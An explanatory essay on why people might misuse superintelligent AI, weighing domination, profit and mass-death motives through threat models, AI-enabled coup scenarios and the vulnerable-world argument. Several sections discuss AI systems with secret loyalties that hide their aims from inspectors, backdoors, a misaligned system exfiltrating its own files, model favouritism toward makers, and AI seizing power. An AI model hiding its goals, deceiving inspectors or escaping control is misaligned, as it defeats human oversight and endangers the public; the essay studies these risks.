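# Why people would misuse superintelligent AI: domination, profit and mass death as motives in threat models

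## Actors, motives and threat models

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that a person intends or knowingly accepts, done with an AI system that does what that person wants. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a bank customer is misusing AI today. The larger worry is what people might do once they could direct a superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers disagree about whom to fear. Some point to people who want to rule, some to people who want money, and some to the few who want nearly everyone dead. Others put cruelty and fanaticism first, and sceptics think a planner gains little from asking about motives.

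### Misuse, misalignment and accident

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the harms of advanced AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets a system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that survive human checking even though it "knows", in a broad sense, that they are wrong. In an accident, there is no adversary, as when an AI agent running a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. The paper also includes structural risks, which arise from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault.

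Other authors categorize the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and groups unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. Real cases can also fit more than one category, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to smuggle its own files out of the company that made it.

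The DeepMind definition counts as misuse only what a user does against the developer's wishes. It therefore excludes the head of an AI company who turns the company's own system against the public, and a government that builds a system to crush its opponents. The wider definition given at the start covers both, as well as an executive who does not want anyone hurt but sells a system knowing that its intended use will hurt people.

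*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment between what the AI brings about and what its ill-meaning user wants. A system that follows instructions perfectly will do harm if instructed to. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the techniques that make a system do what its user wants can raise the risk of misuse, by an amount that depends on the technique and on who has access. Even a complete solution to misalignment would therefore not determine what the people in charge of the system want.

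### Motive, ability and opportunity

Detectives and security analysts share an old rule that an attack succeeds only if the attacker has a reason to attack, the skill and tools to do it, and an opening. A bank clerk with the keys to the vault and an hour alone has the ability and opportunity to steal the money, but won't do it without wanting to. *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, an essay on computer security, lists intent, capability and opportunity, and concludes that an actor who has the first two but finds no weakness to exploit is not a threat. A contributor to SecurityWeek compares the rule to military rules of engagement that forbade engaging anyone who had not shown all three.

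Security analysts tend to write "intent" where detectives write "motive", but the words differ slightly. Intent is the resolve to attack a given target, while motive is the reason for acting, such as greed, fear, revenge or faith. A thief and a spy can both intend to break into the same firm for different reasons.

AI bears most directly on ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the effect as a formula:

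$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI can do, $X$ is the outside access open to the two together, and the result is what the user can do with help. The formula is a schema that nobody has put numbers to, and it does not assume that help always improves performance. Other writers call the gain "uplift", meaning the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from AI help. The formula leaves out motive, so it gives the same result for two users with the same skill, system and access, even if one wants to cure a disease and the other wants to start an epidemic.

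Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that writers on human extinction had studied the technologies at length but neglected the people who might use them. The paper includes a typology of agents who might end humanity on purpose. Torres also compares a world where a peaceable, compassionate species has many technologies that could wipe it out with a world where a warlike species has only one. Someone who counted only the technologies would wrongly conclude that the first world is more dangerous. The thought experiment shows that a list of dangerous capabilities is not enough to determine how much danger there is, though it doesn't show which world ours resembles. Torres also thought that far more people could cause a catastrophe by error than would cause one on purpose, which is a reason not to focus only on malicious actors.

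Most people who have wanted to do enormous harm have lacked the means. If AI supplies the means, the number of people with the motive will matter much more. Having the means can also affect motive. Hardly anyone sets out to rule the world while it is hopeless, but a tool that made it feasible might give that ambition to people who had never seriously considered it.

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause a harm, why, with what means and by what steps, and people use it to choose defences. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of security practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether that response was adequate. None of the questions mentions an attacker, and the group warns against paying too much attention to adversaries. NIST, the United States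 standards agency, focuses more on attackers in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It asks AI developers to write "threat profiles" that each name the harmful task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to the harm. It also asks developers to consider the actors' motivations, willingness and capacity, and how many such actors there may be, when judging how likely the harm is.

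Suppose a model can imitate any voice. A criminal gang would use it to impersonate a finance director and have a clerk send money abroad. Requiring clerks to ring back before paying would stop most of this fraud. A hostile state might use the same capability to spread a false order to evacuate a city, which the ring-back rule would not prevent. NIST similarly observes that a criminal organisation and a state would make different use of software that finds security flaws automatically, so this one capability needs two threat profiles.

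### Eleven kinds of people

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous: through deliberate human action, by mistake, through its environment, or through its own development. He argued that a system made malevolent on purpose would be the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against, because a designer who wants harm can deliberately include every fault that other designers introduce by accident. This argument concerns how bad the worst case could be and does not estimate how many such designers there are.

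A year later, *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) listed the kinds of people who might try. The table shows its eleven entries and the purpose it gives for each, and adds the closest of three aims (domination, profit or mass death).

| Who | Purpose | Nearest aim |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries | Dominance, by means of cyber-weapons and robot soldiers | Domination |
| Governments | Hegemony, control of people, the fall of other governments | Domination |
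| Villains | Taking over the world | Domination |
| Corporations | Monopoly, by illegal destruction of competitors | Profit |
| Black hats (malicious hackers) | Theft of information or resources, or destruction of computer infrastructure | Profit, in part |
| AI safety researchers, if unethical | Funding and secure jobs, which a dangerous AI would seem to justify | Profit |
| Doomsday cults | The end of the world | Mass death |
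| Psychopaths | A place in the history books | None (fame) |
| Depressed people | Suicide by AI | None (their own death) |
| Criminals | A stand-in that takes the risk and the responsibility | None (avoiding blame) |
| AI risk deniers | A demonstration that AI is not dangerous | None (proving a point) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A monopolist dominates a market, and a large enough monopoly over superintelligence would be hard to distinguish from political rule. A hacker who wrecks infrastructure without stealing anything is not after profit. Most criminals presumably want money ultimately, but the purpose listed for them is to escape responsibility, which someone committing any crime might want.

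Four entries fit none of the aims. Someone who wants fame may not care whether it comes from a massacre or a theft, so the harm depends on what will attract attention. A person who wants to die by AI may not want anyone else to die, and depression in itself gives no reason to expect violence against others. The risk denier neither wants nor expects harm, so if the demonstration went wrong, the result would be an accident caused by recklessness rather than misuse.

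Of the eleven entries in Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of potentially dangerous actors, three describe actors who seek domination, three describe actors who seek profit, and only one describes actors who seek mass death. These counts don't show how likely each motive is, because each entry is a kind of actor, and one kind may have millions of members and another a few dozen. Pistono and Yampolskiy write that the important thing is how common such attempts will be and how many such agents there are, but the list includes no estimates, and they describe it as very far from comprehensive. It also mixes organisations, occupations and psychological conditions. The list is a starting point for surveying who might be dangerous, useful mainly because it covers more than the usual terrorists and tyrants.

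### One aim, several motives

An aim is the outcome an actor tries to bring about, such as control of a state. A motive is the reason for wanting it. Actors can pursue the same aim for many different reasons. A motive can also lead to many aims, so someone who wants revenge might try to ruin a rival, a city or a species.

People who want sole control of the world's most capable AI system may take the same first steps for different reasons, in which case an observer who saw only those steps could not tell their motives apart. For example, a defence minister may fear that a rival state will soon have an equally capable system and use it first. An investor may expect sole control to bring in more money than any business has ever made. A preacher may believe that God has chosen him to govern with the system. All three might well begin by placing loyal people inside the company that has the system,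 shutting others out and saying as little as possible.

These actors would respond very differently to deterrence, which works by making someone expect an act to do them more harm than good. In theory, the investor is the easiest to deter. Fines, confiscation and prison all matter to an investor, particularly if detection is likely, and so does a better offer. But the size of the prize makes deterrence difficult, because someone who already controls a superintelligence may be beyond the reach of the courts. The penalty therefore has to take effect before the attempt succeeds.

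Threats can make the minister more dangerous. The minister acts because doing nothing looks riskier than acting, and a rival's threat of retaliation reinforces that belief. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma. Reassurance is more promising, for example through inspections that show how far the rival has got or an arrangement under which neither side can use its system alone. The same reassurance would only suggest to the investor that nobody would stand in the way.

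Much depends on what the preacher believes. If he wants a living congregation to govern, concern for its safety and good opinion restrains him. If he expects the world to end and a reward to follow, prison and death do little to deter him, and he may see punishment as a test of faith. Torres similarly distinguishes states and political terrorists, who tend to value their own survival, from apocalyptic groups, who do not worry about offending supporters because they believe they are fighting the final battle. The preacher is also unlikely to accept that he is misusing AI. Yampolskiy noted that people in the West might consider an AI built by the Islamic State to enforce its religious law malevolent, and that people in the Islamic State might think the same of a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy.

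Access controls, by contrast, stop people with any of the three motives. If the company keeps any one person from gaining sole control of the AI, it does not need to know why that person wanted it. The sceptics' case rests on this point. The case is weaker when someone already has that control, because defenders must then ask again what that person wants.

Each of these three people wants power as a means to something else, and would in principle accept a substitute. The minister would accept a disarmed rival, the investor the money, and the preacher a world that obeyed God under some other ruler. Someone who wants to command others for its own sake would accept no substitute, and would count any sharing of control as a loss. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because people who want power for itself seldom admit it, most people have mixed motives, and a ruler who seized power out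 of fear may keep it because those he wronged would punish him if he let go. Pistono and Yampolskiy give "dominance" as the purpose of militaries, which might want it either as a means or for its own sake.

Deciding which motive, if any, planners should fear most requires weighing how many people hold each motive, how likely they are to act on it if they can (their propensity), how close they are to the most capable systems, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. The most common motives need not be the most destructive. Greed is widespread, but greedy people usually need living customers to profit from. The wish to kill everyone is surely rare, but one person who acted on it successfully would be enough to kill everyone. People who want to rule may be fewer than the greedy, but they have reason to seek the offices that will one day direct these systems.

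## The case that people who want to rule are the main danger

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. The case for fearing would-be rulers most is that AI could do all this work and leave nobody in a position to refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this case in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. They have in mind AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. These systems would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and robots could replace soldiers and manual workers. They think such a coup could happen even in an established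 democracy, and that leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt one.

### Why a coup needs other people

In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state who came to office lawfully removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, very few of them in established democracies. Executive coups are more likely there. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to authoritarian rule.

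In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how military coups work. Few soldiers want to fire on their comrades, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station, announce that the army is with them and count on silence being taken as agreement. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the rest do not know how many others object.

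A coup needs a few people to act and many more to go along with it, and that larger group can later withdraw its support. In Ghana, military rulers eventually gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with them.

Refusing an order can warn the public even when it doesn't stop the order. Davidson and colleagues mention the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals alerted the public, and Nixon resigned the following year. An AI system that simply complied would have given no such warning.

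Could AI replace so many people? Davidson and colleagues estimate how many human-level workers the largest AI company could run by 2030:

$$N = \frac{10^{23}}{c}, \qquad 10^{13} \le c \le 10^{17}$$

The numerator is the number of calculations per second that the company might have available, and $c$ is the number needed to match one human brain. The result is between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as the average American worker, so the copies would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much calculation a brain does. The estimate also makes the large assumption that AI will use its calculations as efficiently as a brain does. Even 5 million is more than the number of active soldiers in any country, though holding a city would also require robots.

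### Armies and offices that answer to one person

A leader could openly arrange for AI systems to obey him. Davidson and colleagues call this "singular loyalty" and think it could arise without anyone planning a coup. They imagine an AI company that replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reply that limits would slow the work. The system will then help with anything unethical but legal, which may include preparations for a later coup.

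In one example, a country rushes to deploy robot soldiers because a rival is doing the same. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order. In another example, a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put his directives first and barely check whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it.

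Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and it is hard to specify what else a system should obey. "Follow the law" is little help when a president and a supreme court disagree about what the law requires. Davidson told Filan that existing American law might permit robot soldiers that follow only the president. He thinks this would violate the intention of the Constitution, but its text doesn't address robot armies.

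Filan raised a difficulty with making robot armies loyal to the law. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and a robot army loyal to British law would presumably have stopped them. Davidson conceded that strict legal loyalty might lock in too much, and said he had not thought much about how much good has come from lawbreaking. The remedy looks worst in countries where the law already serves a tyrant, because robots that enforced it faithfully would protect him.

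Citizens would lose other forms of leverage too. A general strike has little effect if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Davidson and colleagues also compare AI with oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they do not need to tax them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be equally free to neglect its citizens.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

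A company executive probably could not openly ask an army to program its robots to obey him. He would need a secret loyalty, which is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. Davidson and colleagues think executives at leading AI companies are the most likely to use secret loyalties, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try.

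Once AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to each new generation. Governments and armies might eventually adopt systems descended from it without knowing whom those systems really serve.

In experiments, researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged this deception basic and easy to discover. They thought it would be very difficult for someone to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system without coworkers noticing, though they expect this to change when AI takes over the coworkers' jobs. They also distinguish secret loyalties from backdoors, which make a system misbehave only in a few situations chosen in advance. A secretly loyal system would have to serve its master in situations nobody had foreseen, so demonstrations of backdoors are only weak evidence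 that anyone could build such a system.

More recent evidence concerns a much milder form of partiality. In the preregistered study *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 kinds of prompt to ask 21 AI models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. They checked whether models were kinder to their own maker than to its competitors, on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, with xAI's scoring highest at 0.15. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

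The result is relevant to secret loyalties because users could not have noticed the bias in ordinary conversation. Finding it took a large statistical comparison. But Finke and Casper leave open whether any company intended the bias, and a model that is lenient about its maker's billing problems is very different from one that would help its maker overthrow a government. The study is also weakened by its use of a Google model to help choose the news stories, since Google was among the companies tested.

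### The strongest systems in few hands

The third risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that a few people will have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Only a handful of organisations can afford to build it, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number further. The leader may also widen its lead, because the company whose AI is best at AI research can use it to build even better AI. Inside the leading organisation, a chief executive or an official could then restrict the best systems to a small circle, citing security.

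Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. A president could ask the AI how to overcome opposition to a loyal robot army, and an executive could use it to give AI systems secret loyalties that outside inspectors, with weaker AI, could not find. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough for a coup on its own. He told Filan that a coup that relied only on the AI's advice, with no loyal systems in the army or the government, would depend on more speculative assumptions, such as that a superintelligence could quickly design an arsenal and build it in a few automated factories.

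One of the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* shows how a head of state might use such access:

1. He puts all advanced AI development under a new government agency, citing national security.
2. He obtains sole personal use of a huge AI workforce that surpasses people at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
3. His party wins landslide elections with messages that the AI has tailored to voters.
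4. He has the AI watch the population and find legal grounds for prosecuting selected opponents.
5. He uses it to stage a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
6. With public opinion on his side and few checks left, he dissolves the legislature and appoints his own governing body.

Today each step would need people who might object. Campaign staff might leak the plans, prosecutors might refuse a political case, and the technicians who staged the attack would know that the foreign power was innocent. In the scenario, AI does these jobs. Much of the scenario also looks like ordinary politics. Winning elections and centralising a security programme are legal, so an opponent who waited for a plainly illegal act might wait until the fifth step.

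However, the scenario's protagonist faces rather passive opponents. The courts do nothing, no other party obtains good AI, and the agency's own staff accept that one man has the best systems to himself. The 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent loss of control. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues explain the harm more fully than they explain why correction would fail.

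### Whom Amodei fears, and in what order

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He worries that terrorists and other small groups will use it to cause destruction, but he thinks people should worry more, "likely substantially more so", about larger and more established actors using it to take or keep power.

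Amodei compares advanced AI to a country of geniuses. A small group would get hold of a few of the geniuses, while a government might own the entire country. The government could then run armies of drones, read every electronic communication to find dissenters, adapt propaganda to each citizen over years, and get better strategic advice than any ruler has ever had. Amodei, like Davidson and colleagues, observes that autocrats today are limited by what their subordinates are willing to do. He fears that AI would remove this limit, and that one country with a large enough lead could impose a dictatorship on the whole world.

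Amodei ranks four possible culprits by severity. He considers their access to AI, their existing political power and any history of repression, but does not say how much weight he gives each factor.

| Rank | Actor | Reason for concern | What limits the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | Second-best AI in the world, autocratic rule, a working surveillance state | Fewer advanced chips than the United States |
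| 2 | Democracies with strong AI | AI needs so few operators that leaders could get round the usual safeguards | Legal safeguards and norms, some of them eroding |
| 3 | Other non-democracies with large datacentres | They could seize the datacentres and the AI running there | They mostly do not develop leading AI themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | Expertise, datacentres and influence over many millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

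Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for him to include AI companies, but he also has an interest in the rest of the list. He wants to stop the sale of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also wants democracies to use AI for defence, and Anthropic sells it to them for that purpose. These interests don't refute his arguments, and he probably would not have warned that AI companies could brainwash their customers if he cared only about his company's reputation. Still, readers have reason to look for independent support for his ranking, particularly for putting companies last.

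Davidson's work gives only partial support. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists the leaders of AI projects before heads of state among the biggest risks. But in the interview, Davidson thought a company faced a much higher technical hurdle than a president. The company would have to keep its systems' loyalties secret for years, and a new test might expose them at any time, whereas the president could openly demand loyal systems and claim a right to them. He also thought China and Russia were especially vulnerable to executive coups because their rulers have already removed most of the obstacles.

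Davidson compared would-be rulers with would-be mass killers more explicitly than Amodei did. He argued that many people want more power, and those who direct AI will already have a lot of it. Few people want everyone dead, and most of those who do have little access to anything. Almost all powerful people would also support defences against a plague, while some of them would profit from a coup. He also found it easier to imagine a dictatorship that lasted indefinitely than a biological attack that killed everybody. He therefore ranked coups as less important than a takeover by AI itself but more important than AI-assisted terrorism, though he said he had not thought about the comparison in depth.

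The argument about numbers persuasively shows that more people in positions of influence want power than want extinction. But it does not show that they want absolute power or would break the law to get it, and *AI-Enabled Coups* explicitly makes no claim about how many would.

### Ambition, fear and good intentions

Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible attempts to seize power start with someone who wants only somewhat more power than he has. A chief executive might first have the company's AI present his political views favourably, then use it to defeat a regulation, and later use it to get rid of a board that objects. Davidson thinks company leaders are quite likely to use AI to extend their influence somewhat, but less likely to take a plainly outrageous step such as making an AI secretly loyal to them.

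Others, like the defence minister described earlier, may seize power because they fear a rival will do so first. If AI can build better AI, as Amodei expects, a small lead could become impossible to overtake, and whoever came second might be subjugated permanently. Amodei concludes that democracies must stay ahead. A Chinese official who accepted the same premises could conclude that China must, which would create a security dilemma. The same fear can arise within a country, for example in a general who believes the president is about to take control of the robots.

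A person may also believe that the world would be better off under his control. Davidson and colleagues mention people who want to further an ideology, and people who think that a global catastrophe will follow if they do not take over. Such a person may be sincere, and might even be right about the catastrophe. But sincere people can be wrong, and a ruler served by AI would have fewer people around him to point out mistakes. His supporters would have to take his goodwill on trust, because once machines could do their jobs, he could dismiss all of them, including the allies who had put him in power.

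Leaders who expect to be prosecuted have a different reason to hold on to office. The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that some people thought Caesar marched on Rome because his enemies had sworn to put him on trial as soon as he gave up his army. Such a leader may care little for power itself but keep it to avoid prison. Harsher penalties for abuse of office deter leaders who have not yet abused it, but they give guilty leaders more reason to stay. A promise of immunity would make them more willing to leave, but it would also weaken the deterrent. AI makes the problem worse if it lets an unpopular leader stay in office without the help of people who want him gone.

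A person can have any of these motives without being cruel or fanatical, though a cruel or fanatical ruler would presumably do more harm. The motives may also change over time, and psychologists disagree about whether power itself changes how people behave.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

A dispute among the founders of OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish such motives from outside. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2017 they negotiated over who would control a planned for-profit company. Their emails became public through a lawsuit Musk brought against OpenAI in 2024.

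In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He worried that the proposed arrangement could give Musk sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever thought his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Sutskever also asked why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk answered angrily that the others should either leave or keep OpenAI a non-profit.

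The emails are good evidence that people at the top of an AI company suspected one another of wanting too much power, but much weaker evidence that any of them did. Sutskever and Brockman had a stake in the negotiation, and someone can demand control of a company because he distrusts his partners' competence or wants to protect his investment. Sutskever's best argument applies whatever Musk's motive was. A structure that lets one man become a dictator is dangerous even if he doesn't want to be one, because he may change his mind or hand control to someone else.

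Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle the question. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit, and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he called the case a tale of "altruism versus greed". OpenAI's lawyers accused him of trying to sabotage a competitor and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, argued that he had known of the for-profit plans since at least 2017 and had pushed for them. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

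The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the charity. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The founders had feared in 2017 that AGI could lead to a dictatorship, but the jury did not have to decide whether anyone had wanted to rule through it. By the time of the decision, both sides were mainly accusing each other of wanting money or commercial advantage.

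### Would rivals prevent it?

The most promising protection against a would-be ruler is another powerful actor who does not want to be ruled. Davidson told Filan that even two separate AI companies would help a great deal. Each could use its own AI to check the other's for secret loyalties. An army could also have one company's system operate a robot and give the other's the power to switch it off, so a plotter would have to corrupt both systems.

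This works only if the two are about equally capable. Amodei makes the same point about states, which can use drones to fight drones and better security to resist better hacking only if their AI is comparable to the attacker's. He doubts that nuclear weapons would make up for a large disadvantage in AI, because AI might find ways to disable them, or a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to retaliate.

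Foreign rivals may also do little to protect people from their own government. Amodei fears a world of several AI-equipped autocracies that can't conquer one another but can each repress their own population. Preventing a coup requires rivals inside the country, such as other companies, courts with their own technical experts, and a legislature that can inspect the executive's actions. A race between two governments might weaken these domestic checks, since each could claim it needed to centralise AI to win.

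Spreading AI more widely also carries a risk, because the more people have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them wants to kill on a large scale. Someone who fears only terrorists would want as few people as possible to have access, but someone who fears coups would consider it most dangerous for just one person to have it. Davidson and colleagues propose a compromise in which several trusted bodies have access to the most dangerous capabilities, or at least oversee their use, while the public gets most of the others.

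### How many accomplices would be enough?

Until machines can replace nearly everyone, a plotter will need human help. Davidson said that if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a planned coup, the news would get out. He also expected armies to use hundreds of specialised systems in different weapons rather than put one company's chatbot in charge, and contractors and military engineers would review many of the designs. Armed forces already look for foreign spies and sabotage, and the same checks might uncover an executive's scheme. He thought these difficulties might make a company coup impossible.

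But the plotter does not need to replace everyone. By Singh's account, a small part of an army can win if the rest stay out of it, and Davidson suggested that 10% of a robot army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. So it is important to decide beforehand what the others should do. Robots that stand still when they receive conflicting orders would not resist whoever had prepared the loyal 10%, even though standing still sounds safe.

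Human accomplices do not have to know that they are helping with a coup. An official who buys robots from a single supplier may think he is saving money, and an engineer who removes a legal check may think it was causing delays. So although the need for accomplices makes a coup much harder before automation is widespread, the danger would begin well before machines had replaced every soldier.

Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the figure "very made up". He assumed about a 40% chance that a leader would be willing to do something outrageous and about a 40% chance that the attempt would succeed. That gives 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the number should be higher because a company and a president could each attempt a coup. The calculation is useful mainly for seeing what the estimate depends on. The probability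 that a leader is willing is a guess about motive, and halving it would halve the result.

### Could the AI take the power instead?

Filan raised a different objection with Davidson. An executive who made an AI secretly loyal to him would have proved that AI can hide its goals, so he should worry that it is deceiving him too and will keep the power it helps him seize. Filan added that heads of AI companies live comfortably, so even a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything to an AI should deter them.

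Davidson replied that the executive might have good reason to trust the system. The company could train it to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests of its own, which the system had never learned to pass. An AI taught to deceive inspectors through a large research effort may still be unable to deceive the company that taught it. And a company already selling the system to the public would have decided that the risk of misalignment was acceptable.

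He did accept part of Filan's argument. A plotter would probably have to rush his AI into the army before a competitor's systems got there, and someone worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that. How much protection this hesitation offers depends on why the plotter wants power. A comfortable executive who wants a little more influence has a lot to lose. A president who expects to go to prison has much less to lose, and a general who thinks a rival is about to hand the army to an equally untrustworthy AI may believe that waiting is riskier.

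If the plotter wrongly believed that the AI was loyal, his mistake would not protect anyone else. The coup could still succeed, and he would rule until the AI turned on him. The public would already have lost its power to him, and would be no better placed to take it back from the AI.

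## The case that people who want mass death are the main danger

A would-be ruler has to overcome everyone who might resist, and needs people left alive to obey. Someone who wants people dead only needs a way of killing that is much easier to use than to defend against, and can act without followers or high office. Amodei therefore fears the strongest actors when the aim is power, since few governments and companies could hope to rule the world. When the aim is destruction, he fears the much larger number of ordinary individuals, because millions of them could use a weapon that required no special skill.

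The case for treating people who want mass death as the main danger is that AI could give almost everyone the ability to kill millions. In the past, people have rarely had both that ability and the desire to use it. The harm might also be permanent, since extinction, unlike tyranny, cannot be reversed. Amodei makes this argument too, although he worries more about people who seek power.

### Knowledge in place of factories

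In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) thought that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would let small groups and individuals in the twenty-first century cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In the twentieth century, building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large facilities. Joy also pointed out that an organism or machine that copies itself can keep spreading, unlike a bomb, which explodes once.

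Joy's alarm began with a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which quoted a passage about a future in which machines make human work unnecessary. Joy was troubled to find some merit in the passage, then learned on the next page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years. This reminded him of a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had trained in mathematics rather than molecular biology.

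That remark contains most of the later argument. Kaczynski had a motive, a powerful mind and years of patience, but the wrong expertise. If an AI could supply that expertise, his field of study would not matter. Joy treated intelligent machines mainly as a danger in their own right, while later writers worried that they would teach murderers how to kill. Joy also wrote that the world was already "on the cusp" of this new kind of evil, but in the quarter of a century since, no lone individual has killed on anything like the scale he feared.

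### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, "easy nukes", he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. This is physically impossible, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the research.

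Bostrom argues that hundreds of cities would probably be lost in that imaginary world, because hundreds of people would each choose to destroy one. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He expects some to act from ideological hatred, nihilism or revenge, and others because of delusions, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. The residual therefore includes many people who don't want all or nearly all humans dead, and so are not omnicidal actors. An extortionist who blows up a city wants money, and may be horrified when others do the same. The bombers' separate acts could together end civilisation even if they share no goal and don't know of one another.

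Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The more harm a weapon does per use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten such devastation. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive in a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if they could use that year to make a biological agent that would kill billions, he expects civilisation to last only a few years. One group would be enough, and at least two terrorist organisations have already sought such weapons.

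He doubts that making people less murderous would reduce the risk much. He estimates that if better care for troubled people, or some other reform, halved the apocalyptic residual, the risk would fall by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. It might enable one person to kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the residual would prevent devastation only if the whole residual were enough to devastate civilisation and half of it were not. The range covers about four tenfold steps, and halving the residual is equivalent to only 0.3 of a step, because $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$. Dividing 0.3 by 4 gives 7.5%, which is in the middle of his estimate.

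Screening people is more useful while a technology is new and only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Once ordinary people can use it, Bostrom sees no general protection except surveillance and policing good enough to stop almost every attempt. He acknowledges that a government could use such a system against its citizens.

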